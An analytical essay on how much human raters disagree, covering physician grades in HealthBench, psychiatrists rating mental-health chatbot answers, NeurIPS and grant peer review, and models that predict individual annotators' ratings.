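HealthBench, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2025 to evaluate AI answers to health questions, includes 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether an answer met one of 34 written criteria, which cover matters such as asking for missing information, expressing uncertainty and referring emergencies. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94 percent of them. Graders disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

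Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, divided the variance in the grades into three parts. The physician's identity explained 2.4 percent, the criterion explained 15.8 percent, and 81.8 percent was residual.

The 2.4 percent measures only whether a physician marks criteria as met more often than others do overall. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about expressions of uncertainty might look average. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criterion itself fell by half, which suggests that about 8 percent of the variance comes from physicians being strict on different criteria. A model that learned from each physician's past grades might gain more than the 2.4 percent implies.

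Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8 percent as pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case itself. If all the physicians agree that one answer is excellent and another is dangerous, the difference between those grades still goes into the residual unless the criterion explains it.

The rate of disagreement gives a rough estimate of the real split. Score each grade as 1 if the physician marked the criterion as met and 0 if not. The squared difference between two grades is then 1 when the physicians disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is the disagreement rate, about 0.22. The average squared difference between two independent grades of the same case is also twice the variance within a case:

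variance within a case = 0.22 / 2 = 0.11

The total variance is 0.18, so differences between physicians grading the same case make up about three-fifths of it. Subtracting the known parts gives the rest:

| Source | Variance | Share of total (%, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.029 | 16 |
| Other differences between cases | 0.042 | 23 |
| Physician's leniency | 0.004 | 2 |
| Pattern and occasion | 0.106 | 58 |

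More than a quarter of the residual therefore comes from real differences between cases. Leniency accounts for only about 4 percent of the disagreement. In the 1981 survey of federal judges, it accounted for 16 percent on another yes-or-no question, whether to imprison someone. No physician graded the same case twice, so the 58 percent can't be divided into pattern and occasion, and it could include a lot of inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

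Differences between cases, including the criterion, make up 39 percent of the variance in physicians' grades, so a model that doesn't know who is grading can have a correlation of at most √0.39, or about 0.63, with a single grade. Two physicians' grades of the same case correlate at about 0.39. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1, the AI grader they discuss, is near its limit because it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But a model that learned the physicians' shared view could agree with a single physician more closely than another physician does.

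### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases physicians disagree on. For part of the dataset, another group of physicians had already labelled the type of uncertainty in each user's question. Some questions were ambiguous or left out information, which a follow-up question could resolve. Others had no clear answer in medicine.

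| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0 |

Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the rate of disagreement, but medical uncertainty made almost no difference. This may be because physicians can agree on how to handle an open medical question, for example by saying that the evidence is unclear. But when patient information is missing, one grader may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a frail 80-year-old.

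The comparison is observational, and Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for the criterion being graded in this analysis. Criteria about asking for context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30 percent, so part of the difference may come from what physicians were grading rather than from the missing information. A better test would add the missing facts to the same questions.

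According to Borgohain and Mariathas, these labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, despite the doubled rate. The figure is low partly because, with two graders, much of the variation is chance. Even someone who knew that a case had a 28 percent chance of disagreement could not say whether its two physicians would disagree.

Other features predicted less of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgment, such as whether something was appropriate, than about factual or procedural ones, though the three language models that classified the criteria differed a good deal in their answers. The wording and length of criteria and answers together explained only 1.2 percent of the disagreement. Physicians grading in their own specialty disagreed as much as those outside it, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess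 each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. A model using the full text of each case did no better than chance at identifying the disputed cases.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Leniency had a much larger effect in a study of mental health answers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four chatbots. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples, then independently gave each answer eight scores from 1 to 5.

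The ICC for a single psychiatrist, which here is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. The boundaries scale measured how clearly the chatbot explained its limitations. Psychiatrist A's average on it was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low. That doesn't follow, because alpha also counts it as disagreement when one psychiatrist scores higher overall than another. If A scores three answers 4, 4 and 5 and C scores them 2, 2 and 3, they rank the answers identically, yet alpha, calculated with squared differences, is −0.36. The ICC for boundaries was low but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended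 very slightly to rise and fall together.

Raters who disagree with each other can still be easy to predict individually. C gave 92 percent of answers a 2 for boundaries, so always guessing 2 would usually be right. In an interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. If chatbots began adding the reminder, C's scores should rise sharply and A's might not change. A model of C would then remain accurate only if it had learned C's rule and not just C's average score.

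The interviews suggested three different outlooks. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would drive people away. C emphasised cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its users. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled rather than measurement error. The interviews support this conclusion well for boundaries, but less well for the other scales. The psychiatrists explained their ratings after finishing them, and none of them rated an answer twice, so some of the disagreement could still be inconsistency.

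It is also unclear whether C was strict about everything. C's averages were 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for likelihood of harm, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most danger. But they also say that 5 was the best score on every scale. If so, C thought the answers were safer than the other two did, and was strict about disclaimers and empathy but not about harm. This reading seems more likely, because the other would mean that C considered nearly all the answers extremely harmful.

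Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement by how far the scores for each answer were, on average, from that answer's mean score. The average distance was 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for answers about ADHD, the lowest. Disagreement was marginally higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so the psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every topic.

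### Comparing the two studies

HealthBench's 2.4 percent is the share of variance that comes from the grader's leniency, while the psychiatrists' ICCs are the share that comes from the answer being graded, so they aren't directly comparable. The closest HealthBench equivalent to an ICC is the share of variance that comes from the case when everyone applies the same criterion. Using the estimates above, that is 0.042 / (0.181 − 0.029), or about 0.28, which is close to the psychiatrists' highest ICC. A single grade is therefore not much more reliable in HealthBench than in the psychiatry study.

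The studies do differ on leniency, and there are several possible reasons:

- **Scale.** On a five-point scale, one doctor can use 4 for an ordinary answer and another can use 2. With only "met" and "not met", a difference in strictness matters only for answers near the borderline.
- **Task.** HealthBench physicians checked whether an answer met a specific written criterion. The psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy, and had more freedom to apply their own standards.
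- **Number of raters.** C provided a third of all the psychiatrists' ratings. In HealthBench, removing the grades of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Three people are also too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general differ.

Neither study tested these explanations. To do so, researchers could have the same doctors grade the same answers on both kinds of scale.

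The studies' findings on missing context are more consistent. Psychiatrist B told interviewers that raters have to imagine the person receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### Agreement on answers about psychosis

Narrow yes-or-no questions can produce much higher agreement. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbots' answers to users with delusions or hallucinations. They developed seven questions with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, including whether the answer validated the delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. They tested the questions on practice examples and rewrote those that raters disagreed on. Two people then judged 64 answers on all seven questions, and their agreement across the 448 pairs of judgments had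 a kappa of 0.80.

The two raters had no clinical training, so the result doesn't show that psychiatrists would agree. The single kappa also pools all seven questions. If the usual answer is "yes" to some and "no" to others, recognising that raises the raters' kappa even if they can't tell a better chatbot answer from a worse one. Reese and colleagues report kappas for each question only for AI judges, measured against the answers the two raters settled on after discussion. A majority vote of three AI models reached a kappa of 0.97 on whether the chatbot's answer failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or expanded on the delusion.

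Some of the agreement was possible because Reese and colleagues had settled the disputed questions in advance. They count any practical advice as a fault unless it is a referral to professional help, whereas psychiatrist B considered practical next steps one of the most important parts of a good answer. They also count challenging a delusion as a fault, although they note that guidelines for clinicians treating psychosis recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A chatbot may have good reason to be more cautious than a therapist, but that is a value judgment the raters did not have to make, and their kappa doesn't measure whether other clinicians would accept it.

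## Reviewers of papers and grant proposals

Journals, conferences and funders usually ask reviewers for an overall score, so reviewers are about as free to apply their own standards as the three psychiatrists were. A conference can also send the same real submission to two separate groups of decision-makers, which a court cannot do with a case. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done this twice.

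### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, when they chaired the conference, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and had two independent committees review each one. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with five times as many papers. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who weighed the reviews and recommended a decision.

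| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting decisions (%) | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept (%) | 49.4 | 50.6 |

(Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0 percent for the conflicts in 2014, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9.)

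The committees turned down most papers, so much of their agreement was on rejections. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at their average rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of them. Cohen's kappa is 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

The 23 percent is also a little too low, because it counts 118 papers as agreements when their authors had withdrawn them from both committees after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the papers they both decided. About half of the accepted papers would still have changed with a different committee.

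Many of the conflicts were close calls. The conflict rate falls to 16 percent if we ignore conflicts that would have been resolved by changing a decision the area chair had marked "could go up" or "could go down." But on 24 papers, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least about which papers should get the most prestigious slots, such as talks. One set of committees picked 29 papers for these slots, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

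*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that these two experiments are still the only direct measurements at a machine-learning conference. Huang used public scores from ICLR, a similar conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no clear trend. The real rate is probably higher, because the same method predicted 21.9 percent for the 2021 experiment, where the actual rate was 26.6 percent.

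Reviewers have since started using language models, but this seems to have changed average scores very little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, another large conference, that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a rule that banned these tools or one that allowed limited help. Committees accepted about 27 percent of papers under each rule. Many reviewers admitted breaking the rules, and we can't tell from equal averages whether reviewers now agree with each other more or less.

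### How much of a score comes from the paper

Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

score = paper + reviewer's offset + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The offset is the reviewer's level, and the reviewer's own opinion combines pattern and occasion. The estimated variances were 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the opinion. Offsets therefore account for 16 percent of the disagreement between reviewers, whereas level accounted for 39 percent of the disagreement about prison time in the 1981 survey of judges. Once the offsets are removed, the paper and the opinion contribute about equally to the variance in scores, so Cortes and Lawrence conclude that half of a typical score is subjective.

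The scores of the two committees suggest that less than half the variance in a review score comes from the paper. If the paper supplied half, the averages of three reviewers' scores should have correlated at 0.75 between committees. They correlated at only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence take the 0.55 as support for their model because they compare it with 0.50, but 0.50 is the correlation the model predicts between two single reviews.

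*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) works backwards from the 0.55 instead, and its estimate implies that the paper accounts for only 29 percent of the variance in a single review. The gap may come from discussion, because reviewers who read each other's reviews tend to move closer together. In a model fitted to one committee's scores, that convergence looks like an effect of the paper's quality, a problem Huang describes in the ICLR data.

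Studies of journals and funders give similar figures:

- Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts.
- Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They also quote a figure for the Austrian Science Fund, whose 23,414 ratings Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) had studied.
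- Butters, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Applicants as reviewers*, studied a competition at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany in which applicants scored each other's proposals.

| Reviews | Share of variance from the paper or proposal (single review) |
|---|---|
| Journals, average of 48 studies | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS 2014, implied by the two committees | 0.29 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 |
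| Four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Volkswagen Foundation applicants | 0.09 |

(Bornmann and colleagues pool intraclass correlations with squared correlations, so the first row is only roughly comparable. Their average kappa was 0.17, about half the NeurIPS figure, but NeurIPS compared whole committees.)

With a share of 0.29, a model with complete information about the paper but none about the reviewer can reach a correlation of at most √0.29, or about 0.54, with a single review.

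*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* measures agreement on pairwise comparisons, the kind of judgment that developers use to train reward models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer's score put a paper above another, independent reviewers' scores gave the same order 61 percent of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution and ties don't matter, the expected agreement is

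1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the share of variance from the paper. An agreement rate of 61 percent corresponds to a ρ of 0.34, the same as the journal average.

Adding reviewers would help, but only gradually. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per proposal to bring the reliability of the average score to 0.75. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of NeurIPS, increasing the number of reviews per paper from three to eight raises the acceptance rate of papers ranked between the top 3 and top 10 percent from 74 to 90 percent. The simulation ranks papers by whatever reviewers' judgments have in common.

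### When the proposals are all good

In a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers gave 83 ratings to 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different ones. As OpenGrants' *Grant Funding Fundamentals* points out, all 25 were high-quality applications, so the result suggests that reviewers can't tell good proposals from excellent ones. It is little evidence of whether they can recognise a bad one, though people often cite the study as proof that grant reviewers do not agree at all.

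*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar contrast within one set of applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best. These rates were almost the same for more and less expert pairs.

A narrow range of quality can also make reviewers look more consistent than they are. At the Foundation Dam, scores were on average only 0.54 points from the proposal's mean on a seven-point scale, the smallest distance among the four Norwegian funders. But its ICC was the lowest, because its proposals received such similar scores. A narrow range of quality may be why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on EU research grants. The paper partly attributes that agreement to the high quality of the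 proposals.

In 2024, the Volkswagen Foundation used two processes to select from the same 140 proposals. It selected ten using applicants' scores and eleven using a conventional panel, and three were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about 0.8. Reviewer inconsistency explains only part of the difference between the lists, because staff removed half the proposals before the panel saw them. Butters and colleagues also simulated repeats of the applicants' process, and on average 5.5 of the ten winners won again. That figure is probably too high, because the simulated repeats drew on the original reviews. Stafford reports in *Distributed Peer Review* that Dutch panels judging the same proposals also agreed more than chance would predict.

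Reviewers may not be responding mainly to the proposal's text, either. In a Dutch competition for €800,000 grants, a randomly chosen half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) reports no detectable difference between the two groups' rankings.

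### What reviewers notice

Reviewers who hold the same values can disagree because they notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) split the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate criticisms. Only 34 percent of one committee's criticisms also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 81 percent of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

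Some of the criticisms were also wrong. A language model compared the concrete ones with the final version of the paper and judged that the paper clearly refuted 18 percent of them. Authors may have corrected the paper after the review, so the share that was wrong at the time is probably lower. Still, reviewers' own opinions, as Cortes and Lawrence's model measures them, must include some oversights and misreadings as well as differences in taste.

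### Traits and connections

Reviewers' age and gender are weak predictors of how much they will disagree. In the Norwegian data, disagreement was 2 percent lower among reviewers of one gender than among an even mix, and 1 percent higher with a typical increase in age diversity. Reviewers whom funders picked for their subject expertise disagreed 15 percent more than others, perhaps because they received more complex applications.

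A trait can matter more when the applicant shares it. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, studied 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, with this model:

score = proposal + reviewer's leniency + δ × match + error

"Match" is 1 if the reviewer and applicant share the trait and 0 otherwise. Several reviewers score each proposal and each reviewer scores several proposals, so δ measures the difference between matched and unmatched reviewers of the same proposal, after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer usually is. Sharing a gender added 0.02 points to first-round project scores on a five-point scale. Sharing both citizenship and country of work added 0.16 points, or 16 percent of a standard deviation.

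Checking whether panel members share an applicant's citizenship and country helps detect favouritism but barely helps predict scores. For the average applicant, only about 3 percent of panel members matched on both, so these matches explain less than 0.1 percent of the variance in scores. They may still affect who gets funded. Each additional panel member who matched on both was associated with a funding chance about one percentage point higher, where the average chance was 14.2 percent, though this could partly reflect differences in the proposals.

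Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub tested two explanations other than favouritism. If compatriots liked the same kind of research, accounting for similar topics and shared co-authors should have shrunk the effect, but it did not. If they were better informed about each other, they should have given more very low scores as well as more very high ones, but only the high scores became more common. The second test is weaker because favouritism raises all scores, so it could hide the extra low scores that better information would produce.

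Closeness in co-author networks also predicts scores. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Scores rose by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors in the network. Distant reviewers also gave higher scores than very distant ones, although neither had much to gain from helping the authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suspect that schools of thought matter more than personal favours, and that excluding an author's friends as reviewers would not remove the effect.

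But knowing the subject well can make a reviewer harsher. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. Because assignment was random, the lower scores from experts can't be explained by their receiving worse proposals. A model that predicts scores from a reviewer's closeness to a proposal therefore has to distinguish knowing the field from belonging to the applicant's network.

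### Favouritism and better information

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers who worked in the applicant's area were both more biased and better informed. Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li could therefore compare applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

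To measure an application's quality, Li used citations to papers whose text resembled it and which appeared too soon for the grant to have paid for them. This gave a measure for rejected applications too. In simplified form, the analysis is

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

Li found that both c and d were positive. A positive c means that close applicants do better than others of equal quality, which is favouritism. A positive d means that quality makes more difference to the chances of close applicants, so reviewers are better at telling good proposals from bad ones when they come from close applicants.

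Excluding reviewers who work close to a proposal's field removes their expertise along with their bias. Suppose fields A and B each submit 20 proposals, including six excellent ones, and a funder can pay for 12 across both fields. An expert in field A recognises every excellent proposal there but favours the field. An outsider treats both fields equally, but only half of the proposals they choose are excellent.

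| | Funded in field A | Funded in field B | Excellent proposals funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in field A | 8 (6 excellent) | 4 (2 excellent) | 8 |
| Outsider | 6 (3 excellent) | 6 (3 excellent) | 6 |

The expert is unfair to field B, and funds two mediocre proposals from field A while turning down four excellent ones from field B. The outsider would be fairer to field B but would fund two fewer excellent proposals. The real difference is much smaller than in this example, since Li concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

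The harm may also grow over time. In *When the experts are biased*, Li told Love that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. A comparison of proposals submitted to the NIH would leave out any that researchers never wrote.

In principle, a funder could keep the experts and subtract their favouritism from their scores. But it would need a criterion to estimate c and d separately, because a high score for a close applicant could reflect either good judgment or favouritism. Citations are an imperfect criterion, since scientists in the same network may cite each other generously, which would make favouritism look like good judgment. Reviewers' scores also may not predict citations well. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of only 0.05 among 414 papers accepted in 2014, although a low correlation is more likely among papers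 selected partly by score. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations.

### From criteria to an overall score

Reviewers can agree completely on a paper's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose reviewers A and B give a paper the same originality score and the same rigour score. To get an overall score, A weights originality at 70 percent and rigour at 30 percent, and B uses the opposite weights.

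| | Originality | Rigour | A's overall score | B's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper P | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Paper Q | 4 | 7 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

If reviewers A and B weight the criteria differently, A may prefer proposal P while B prefers Q. In the Volkswagen competition, scores on the four criteria strongly predicted the overall score, with originality counting most for both applicants and panellists. But these weights are averages, so many individual reviewers could still differ as A and B do. Each applicant reviewed only four or five proposals, too few to estimate that applicant's four weights.

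Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia proposed replacing reviewers' individual weights with one shared mapping:

1. Collect every review's criterion scores and its overall score.
2. Find the function f from criterion scores to an overall score that minimises the total absolute difference between f's predictions and reviewers' actual overall scores. The only restriction on its shape is that a higher score on a criterion can never lower the result.
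3. Replace each reviewer's overall score with f's prediction from that reviewer's criterion scores.

They considered a family of ways to measure the total difference and proved that only absolute difference meets three requirements they thought any such method should meet. One is that reviewers should not be able to pull the result towards their own opinion by misreporting that opinion.

Minimising absolute differences leads to the median. If 60 percent of reviewers share A's weights and 40 percent share B's, f gives paper P a 6.8 and paper Q a 4.9, the same scores A would give, and B's weights have no effect.

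Whatever f can't predict in an overall score counts as error. That includes carelessness, but also B's considered opinion that rigour matters more, and any merit or fault the review form has no criterion for. A conference might reasonably accept this so that a paper's fate depends less on which reviewers it gets. But f represents the majority's standard, and the method doesn't test whether that standard is good. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some variation can keep an unpopular type of paper from being rejected every time.

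Reviewers who share a mapping can also still disagree about the criteria themselves. In *Structured peer review*, a trial with 107 manuscripts, reviewers at least partly agreed 67 percent of the time on whether authors had stated their study's limitations, but only 52 percent of the time on whether the statistics were sound. Rating criteria separately may still help. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the psychologists Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes found NIH reviewers were more consistent when they rated several criteria than when they gave one overall rating.

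### Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers

NeurIPS chairs have calibrated review scores since at least 2005, meaning they adjust for each reviewer's tendency to score high or low. In 2014, 1,474 reviewers wrote about 6,000 reviews, or roughly four each, which is very little data for estimating how harsh a reviewer is.

Suppose a reviewer's four scores are on average one point below those of the two other reviewers on each paper. She may be harsh, or she may have disliked these four papers, or her colleagues may have been generous. Using Cortes and Lawrence's variances, the error in her estimated offset has a variance of

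(1.27 + (1.27 + 0.24)/2) / 4 ≈ 0.51

This variance of 0.51 is about twice the variance of the offsets (0.24). The best estimate of her harshness is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.51), or about a third of a point. If the chairs added a full point to her score on a fifth paper, they would tend to make it less accurate. Cortes and Lawrence's model makes this kind of cautious adjustment automatically, because it treats offsets as draws from a normal distribution. She would need to review about 34 papers before the best estimate reached 80% of the observed gap.

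Perfectly correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer is would still leave most of the disagreement. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, differences between papers account for 46 percent of the variance in individual scores, and this correction raises that share to only 50 percent.

Hesselberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for grants. They report that stable differences between reviewers explain 3.1 percent of the variance in the size of disagreements, not in the scores themselves. This figure can be low even when leniency causes much of the disagreement. If one reviewer always gives 5 and another always gives 3, all their disagreement is due to leniency, but both are always one point from the average, so knowing who gave a score would explain none of the variation in that distance. Hesselberg and colleagues tested leniency more directly by adjusting all scores for each reviewer's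 usual scoring, which reduced disagreement by about 1.5 percent. Reviewers had about 22 reviews each on average, so errors in the adjustment probably cancelled some of the benefit.

Calibration also assumes that harsh reviewers did not simply receive worse papers. Comparing reviewers of the same paper helps, but only if enough reviewers have papers in common. If theorists review only theory and experimentalists only experiments, low scores in theory could come from strict reviewers or weak papers, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. When each person reviews only one paper, their leniency can't be separated from their opinion of that paper. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub left the European Research Council's outside referees out of their analysis partly for this reason, since most had reviewed a single proposal.

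## Predicting individual annotators

A conference reviewer who writes four reviews leaves too short a record to model. Companies and researchers pay thousands of annotators to label text and AI answers, and these annotators leave longer records. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a public dataset in which 17,280 annotators rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4. Five annotators rated each comment, and each annotator rated at least 20 comments. If any rating above 0 counts as "toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9 percent of the time.

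With this much data, researchers can hide some of the ratings, predict them with and without information about the annotator, and see how much the information helps.

### Three ways to tell a model who is judging

The simplest way to predict an individual annotator's ratings is to give a model a demographic description of that person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) put a line such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" before the text to be rated. A developer can train a model on many such descriptions and ratings, or use demographic prompting, which means asking an existing language model to answer as that person would. A description works for a new annotator without any of their earlier ratings, but the model makes the same prediction about a text for everyone who shares that description.

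A second way is to give each annotator a vector, which is a list of numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to better predict that person's ratings. Suppose a model describes each comment by two numbers, one for how insulting it is and one for how much swearing it contains. Each annotator's vector holds a weight for each number, and the predicted rating is the weighted sum.

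| | Polite insult (4, 0) | Swearing about the weather (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A (0.8, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Annotator B (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both annotators give an average rating of 2, so they would have the same leniency score, but their vectors differ. In real models, the vectors are longer, nobody decides in advance what each number means, and a neural network combines the vectors with the text. A new annotator's vector is useless until that person has rated some texts and the developer has trained the vector on those ratings.

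Some models give each annotator a separate final layer instead of a vector. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of these methods, Xu and Jurgens (2026) prefer vectors when thousands of annotators have given few labels each, because vectors let all the annotators share one network.

The third way is to show the model a sample of the annotator's past labels. The model can infer from these what the annotator tends to object to, so a new annotator needs to label only a few texts and the developer does not have to retrain the model. Those texts need to be ones people disagree about, because texts that everyone labels the same way reveal nothing about an individual. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few labels on highly controversial texts were enough to outperform a model that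 ignored who was judging.

### Jury Learning and its successor

Gordon and colleagues adapted a method that streaming services use to recommend films. A film service predicts how one viewer will rate a film partly from other viewers' ratings of it. Their model had to predict ratings of comments that nobody had rated yet, so it also needed to read the text. It works in four steps:

1. A language model trained on tweets turns the comment into a vector.
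2. The system looks up the annotator's own vector and the vectors for that person's groups, such as gender, race, age and political affiliation.
3. A neural network combines all of these and predicts the annotator's rating.
4. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

The model learns each group vector from the ratings of everyone in the group, which helps it predict the ratings of annotators who have rated few comments. The annotator's own vector captures how that person differs from the group. A moderator can then choose whose predicted ratings to count.

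Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 new comments.

| Information | Average error (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and identity | 0.61 |

Annotator identity reduced the error by 0.20, compared with 0.09 for the groups. Even the smaller reduction may come partly from the training data, because the text-only model learned from one combined rating per comment, while the other two models learned from individual ratings.

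The text-only model was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the full model.

Some of the benefit of knowing who the annotator is may come only from knowing how lenient they are. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding on the same data that a standard classifier predicted individuals' ratings far more accurately when given one number per annotator for how high or low that person usually rates. They did not include this model in their comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 0.20 reflects differences in leniency and how much reflects patterns like those of annotators A and B.

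*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that takes the same three kinds of input but replaces the single network with several smaller ones, called experts, and a gate that picks two or three of them for each rating. Different experts are meant to specialise in how different groups judge.

The evaluation used five datasets, covering toxic comments, offensive comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot answers, and how well doctors talk to patients. The text-only baseline predicted each text's average rating. On the toxicity data, the new model had a lower error than every other model tested in every demographic group. It also did well on the offensiveness and doctor–patient data, but a fine-tuned language model did better on chatbot safety.

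Gordon and colleagues designed Jury Learning for toxicity, but Xu and colleagues' version of it did much worse than the new model on that task. Xu and colleagues had rebuilt it with a different language model, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on such choices. The study also doesn't show how much demographics contribute, because Xu and colleagues did not test the new model with identity alone.

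With demographic prompting and no training, the best of four language models, Llama 3.3 70B, had a smaller average error than a constant guess of the dataset's mean on three of the five datasets. It did worse than the constant guess on the other two, politeness and doctor–patient communication, even though its prompt included both the text and a description of the annotator.

### Demographics compared with identity

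Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from both of these. They trained Llama 3 8B separately on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with demographics, the text with an ID number for the annotator, and all three. They gave it the kind of output layer that developers use in reward models. The data were 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators on five tasks, and the demographics were age, gender, race and education.

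When the texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training, demographics improved predictions on every task. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. When the annotators were also new, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

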